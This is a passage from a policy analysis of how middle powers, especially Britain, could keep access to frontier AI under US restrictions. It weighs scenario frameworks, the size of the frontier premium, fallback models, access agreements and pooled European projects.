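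Governments can afford to build a public model if they accept that it will not be a frontier one. Swiss universities trained one, Apertus, on a national supercomputer and released it in September 2025 for anyone to download. It was well behind the best models of the time. Britain could do the same, but adapting an existing open-weight model would be cheaper and probably give better results. If America then cut off access to its models, the NHS could keep using AI to draft letters, provided it had already checked that the substitute was safe and had enough chips in Britain to run it. British banks would still need Washington's permission to use future frontier models like Mythos.

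## Which strategy suits which path of AI progress?

A government that pays for a national model, signs a long contract with an American developer or invests in chip machinery is betting on how AI will develop. A public model that can draft clinic letters is a sound purchase if open-weight models stay close to the frontier, but it offers little protection if American models pull far ahead. In October 2026, Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil of the Carnegie Endowment published a framework for such decisions based on how fast the best models improve and how large the frontier premium is.

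### Four possible worlds

Progress can be fast or slow and the premium large or small, which gives four outcomes. The Carnegie paper calls fast progress with a large premium "Chokepoint World". In this scenario, one company or a small group develops advanced systems that nobody else can copy. Success depends on huge amounts of compute, and developers have learned to prevent distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Washington keeps enforcing its chip controls, and the gap between American and Chinese models widens. As models gain military and cyber capabilities, security agencies press for tighter limits on who may use them. Allies may lobby for a scheme that gives at least their government agencies access. The paper advises some middle powers to find a place in the supply chain, or some other form of interdependence, that makes Washington reluctant to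 cut them off.

The names of the other three outcomes suggest where they belong. "Tiered Access" fits slower progress with a large premium, where the best models are scarce but governments have time to negotiate over who gets them. "Transform or Die" fits fast progress with a small premium, where nearly everyone can get powerful models and the countries that reorganise fastest pull ahead. "Adopt for Advantage" fits slow progress with a small premium, where a country gains most by making good use of tools its rivals also have.

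The two variables are linked. If progress comes mainly from more compute, it will be fast and will favour the country with the most chips, which makes Chokepoint World more likely. The world may also move from one outcome to another. Where the right choice is unclear, Winter-Levy and colleagues advise governments to keep their options open and insure against the most dangerous futures. But they also warn against waiting for certainty, citing Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a large bet that paid off.

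### How large is the frontier premium?

RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* assumes that having the best model usually brings only a small advantage. It argues that for the great majority of uses, from manufacturing to shipping, a model close to the frontier is good enough if organisations build it properly into their work. It makes exceptions only for military uses. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, expects the advantage to matter much more widely because AI will make competition tighter. High-frequency traders already spend heavily to save microseconds, and he thinks whole industries may come to compete on similarly thin margins. AI-written legal challenges and regulatory filings could also overwhelm governments with weak models.

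The premium is largest when an opponent is also using AI, so it matters more to a bank's security team than to a clinic writing letters. Leicht is less convincing about whole industries. A shipyard also competes on steel, labour and delivery times, and may not lose any orders by using a six-month-old model. A country can therefore be in Chokepoint World for cyber defence and in Adopt for Advantage for clinic letters, so ministers don't have to base every purchase on the same forecast.

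The evidence from 2026 mostly points to fast progress. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks has fallen below five months, and Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 within three months. In June the Five Eyes intelligence agencies warned that models capable of seriously harming governments and infrastructure were months rather than years away, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο «παγκόσμιος πόλεμος» της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of an Axios story.

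There is conflicting evidence about the premium. The same summary describes the open-weight model GLM-5.2 as close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, but general tests and prices are a poor guide to performance on the hardest security work, where open-weight models lag further behind.

The present gap may also depend on how closely Chinese developers can follow American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind without that advantage. Chinese developers can distil American models, reuse efficiency methods that Americans have proved, buy similar training data more cheaply and read researchers' blogs. Some of these practices would be hard to stop. Anthropic has already accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its models.

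Allies' open-weight fallback would be more than a year behind the best American models, instead of about half a year, if American companies stopped all distillation of their models by Chinese developers. If the length of cyber tasks that the best models can handle doubles every five months, a model 13 months behind could handle tasks only about a sixth as long. Holding American models back for safety testing might not narrow the gap. ChinaTalk reasons that a six-month delay would also deprive Chinese developers of about six months of new models to learn from. Allies could then wait longer for both the American model and its open-weight substitute.

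At the end of 2026, office work looks closest to Transform or Die, and cybersecurity to Chokepoint World. A sharp cut in American spending on data centres could slow AI progress in both.

### Adopt, align or pool?

*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers could lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, though they were never going to win the race to build it. They have working bureaucracies and industries to transform, which the least developed countries lack. The paper warns them against half measures and against waiting for a national model that never arrives. Dean Ball, one of its authors, has advised the White House on AI policy. Forethought gives an economic reason for optimism: most of the inputs that complement AI are outside the United States, so much of the value it adds should be too.

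This is good advice if the premium is small, because no single government can then take the tools away. If the premium is large, a country that adopts American AI without guaranteed access becomes more exposed with every service it converts. The paper's summary, which the Foundation for American Innovation published four months before the June cut-off, lists how to guarantee access as an open question, along with how governments will support citizens if income moves from wages to profits, and from the countries that use AI to those that build it.

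Forethought suggests that adoption is a form of protection, because developers lose more by cutting off a large customer. But the customer's losses from a cutoff also grow with adoption, and probably faster. Washington can also overrule the developer, as it did in June when the developer wanted to keep its foreign customers.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers four routes to greater sovereignty. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one superpower, share capacity with other middle powers, or hedge by combining suppliers from several countries.

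Specialising works best in Chokepoint World. Chatham House recommends concentrating on one or two areas and having the power to block foreign takeovers of strategic companies. Hedging works best when the premium is small, because open-weight models make it practical to switch between suppliers. Japan hedges by using American chips and clouds while paying for Japanese-language models for government services. Hedging requires expert buyers, and a country that mixes American and Chinese technology may make both governments suspicious.

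Aligning is the quickest strategy, and the obvious one if Tiered Access arrives. The United Arab Emirates gave up hopes of full independence in return for privileged access to American AI, and had money and energy to bargain with. Chatham House calls the sensible version of this "informed dependence", in which the weaker country puts the terms in writing, keeps enough expertise to judge what it is buying, and keeps a way out. It still relies on one superpower remaining willing and able to supply it. Britain has aligned itself with the United States in most respects and has the expertise, but it has very little in writing.

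Brookings makes the most detailed case for sharing. It proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool the work that needs scale, such as large training runs, computing and testing, while each country kept control of its own applications. They would still buy American technology, but would have enough alternatives that no single supplier could dictate to them. The main tool would be public purchasing. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing 1% of that to the coalition's products would create €20 billion of annual demand, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories.

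Brookings contrasts two earlier European projects, Airbus and the cloud plan Gaia-X. Airbus had binding orders from airlines and one company responsible for delivery. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no single party responsible for a product, and it never produced a rival to the American clouds. A coalition built like Airbus would still face American resistance. The objection to "duplicative initiatives" in the draft State Department letter about Pax Silica didn't name China, so it could be read as covering an allied project too.

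Time is a bigger problem for the Brookings plan. Noetra, the Japanese venture it would build on, aims to have its main models around 2028 and 2030, and Europe's first gigafactories should open around mid-2028. That timetable suits slow AI progress. It could also work if AI advances faster but factories and hospitals still take years to adopt it, which is plausible for robots but doubtful for software.

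Others would have allies depend less on American developers. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, extends her warning about American capture to a later proposal by Leicht to combine Europe's industrial data and skills with American frontier models. Europe would lose little by buying European instead if frontier models have only a small advantage, but a great deal if the advantage is large. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that middle powers share the cost of frontier development and look for new technical approaches, for example in robotics. Leicht replies that scale also helps in the search for new approaches, and that the leading developers have repeatedly introduced such approaches while keeping their lead.

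### What protects a customer?

Any of these strategies would leave allies buying American models for years. Leicht distinguishes three risks they would face. A developer may raise its prices or withhold its best version. It may ration supply, as oil exporters do, because chips are scarce or it wants them for training. Or the customer may lose access altogether.

A customer that can easily change vendors is well protected against price rises. Rationing is harder to avoid because nobody can stockpile a hosted model, but it helps to use data centres in several places, such as Norway, the Gulf and the customer's own country. Leicht thinks no affordable measure removes the risk of a cut-off entirely. He calls a cut-off a "nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility. Washington imposed one in June over a suspected flaw in one model's safeguards, so the risk is less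 remote than he implies. The protections governments and companies usually consider would have worked very unevenly that month.

A contract with Anthropic guaranteeing access would not have helped, because the company could not lawfully have honoured it. A guarantee from the US government would have been worth more. Leicht wants governments to negotiate framework agreements that cover their own use of AI and set conditions for private contracts. He names the Tech Prosperity Deal as perhaps the closest example, but Washington quickly suspended it, which is discouraging. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes America's chance to shape how AI spreads as narrow and probably shrinking, so Washington has some reason to offer better terms soon.

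Even a binding exemption for Britain would probably have failed in June, because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. A useful guarantee would have to list the hospitals, banks and ministries it covers, and the developer would have to verify their accounts in advance.

Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. A 30-day notice period would have outlasted the 18-day dispute, so customers might never have lost Fable. But no government that thinks a model is dangerous will promise to wait a month. Allies could more realistically ask for notice before restrictions that arise from trade disputes, or for extra time for low-risk uses such as clinic letters.

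Most customers could have moved to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in June. But the delay to GPT-5.6 two weeks later showed that using several American companies protects a customer against a single order, not against a general policy. Gupta adds that using several suppliers can make it less clear who is accountable for the result.

**Tested fallback models.** An open-weight model on British servers would have kept working throughout the cut-off, but a hospital that had not already checked the model's drafts for safety might have needed longer than the cut-off lasted to switch to it. Chatham House also advises governments to set money aside and agree terms with alternative suppliers in advance. In June, the Japanese company Sakana AI offered another kind of substitute, Fugu Ultra, which combines publicly available models and, by the company's account, performs at frontier level (Reporter.gr). Its independence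 would be limited by that of the models it combines.

If British officials had held a copy of Fable's weights in their own secure data centre, nobody in Washington could have switched it off remotely. The order might still have forbidden an American cloud company to run it for them, so they would have needed a British operator. Holding weights locally is the strongest protection and the hardest to obtain, because developers fear theft and the US government could refuse to license the export. Leicht would reserve these sites for national-security work.

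Forethought goes further, proposing that allies build secure data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access. It argues that developers would gain too, because the arrangement would strengthen their position against their own government. Washington might oppose the idea for that reason. The Trump administration's "sovereign AI" offer is much weaker. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) explains that partners decide how to configure the systems and what rules govern their use, while the chips, models and cloud remain American in origin or under American control. A data centre of that kind in Britain would have lost access to Fable when everyone else did.

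**Domestic evaluators.** AISI had tested Fable before its release but could not keep it switched on. Evaluators could still have advised ministers on how serious Amazon's finding was, and told hospitals and banks which substitutes were good enough for which tasks. This advice would have been most useful in the first few days.

If the cut-off had lasted a year and covered every American model, only the fallback models and local weights would have kept working, and both would have been falling behind.

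### Britain in each world

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each measure would help Britain, using the likely meaning of Carnegie's four names.

| Measure | Adopt for Advantage (slow, small premium) | Transform or Die (fast, small premium) | Tiered Access (slow, large premium) | Chokepoint World (fast, large premium) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster adoption with easy switching | High | Very high | Moderate | Moderate |
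| Tested fallback and chips to run it | Moderate | High | Moderate | High for routine work |
| AISI's testing | Moderate | High | High | High if it keeps access |
| Written access agreement | Low | Low | Very high | High if Washington honours it |
| Joint bargaining with chip-making allies | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Joint frontier model | Very low | Very low | Moderate | High only if finished in time |

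In Adopt for Advantage, Britain's main problem would be its own slowness in adopting AI. Hospitals and councils could choose from many good, cheap models, and ministers could spend money on training staff and connecting old computer systems. A costly agreement with Washington would give Britain little it could not get elsewhere.

Transform or Die would be much harder on this path, even though access to models would be easy. Criminals would have the same models as the NHS, and companies abroad could reorganise faster than British ones. Britain would need enough chips to run open-weight models at scale, and AISI would have to test those models quickly, because nobody could recall a dangerous one after release. The government would also face Leicht and Ball's question about lost wages and taxes sooner than on the other paths.

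Of the two worlds with a large premium, Tiered Access suits Britain better. Britain has close intelligence ties with the United States and testers whom developers value, and slower progress would leave time to negotiate a proper agreement. The September dispute over AISI shows why the agreement should cover testing as well as use. Without written terms, the White House could move Britain down a tier whenever it changed its mind.

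In Chokepoint World, those ties might not be enough. Each new model would give American officials another reason to restrict access, and Britain has few chokepoints to bargain with. It would need the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to include British access in any deal they made, so it would first have to offer them something, such as AISI's test results or research staff. Brookings lists Britain only among the countries that could join its coalition later, and Britain would be in a weak position if the founding members had already agreed who got what.

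Faster adoption, tested fallbacks and independent testing are useful to Britain in all four worlds, and Britain can begin all three without Washington's agreement. They work best together, since a service that can switch models is safer to expand, and AISI can check the substitute. A written access agreement and joint bargaining are worth pursuing mainly in case the premium turns out to be large. Britain loses little by asking for an agreement, but ministers should be wary of making large concessions on tax or regulation to get one that Washington could suspend.

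A joint frontier model suits the fewest paths. It would be worth its cost only if the premium stayed large, and it would have a reasonable chance of catching up only if progress slowed. Leicht warns that such projects also take a long time to fail, because ministers who have already paid for one keep waiting another year for results and may force public bodies to use an inferior product in the meantime. He is more favourable to European allies sharing a modest developer such as Mistral as an emergency fallback. Britain could contribute to that at far lower cost, provided its hospitals and ministries remained free to buy better models while they were available.
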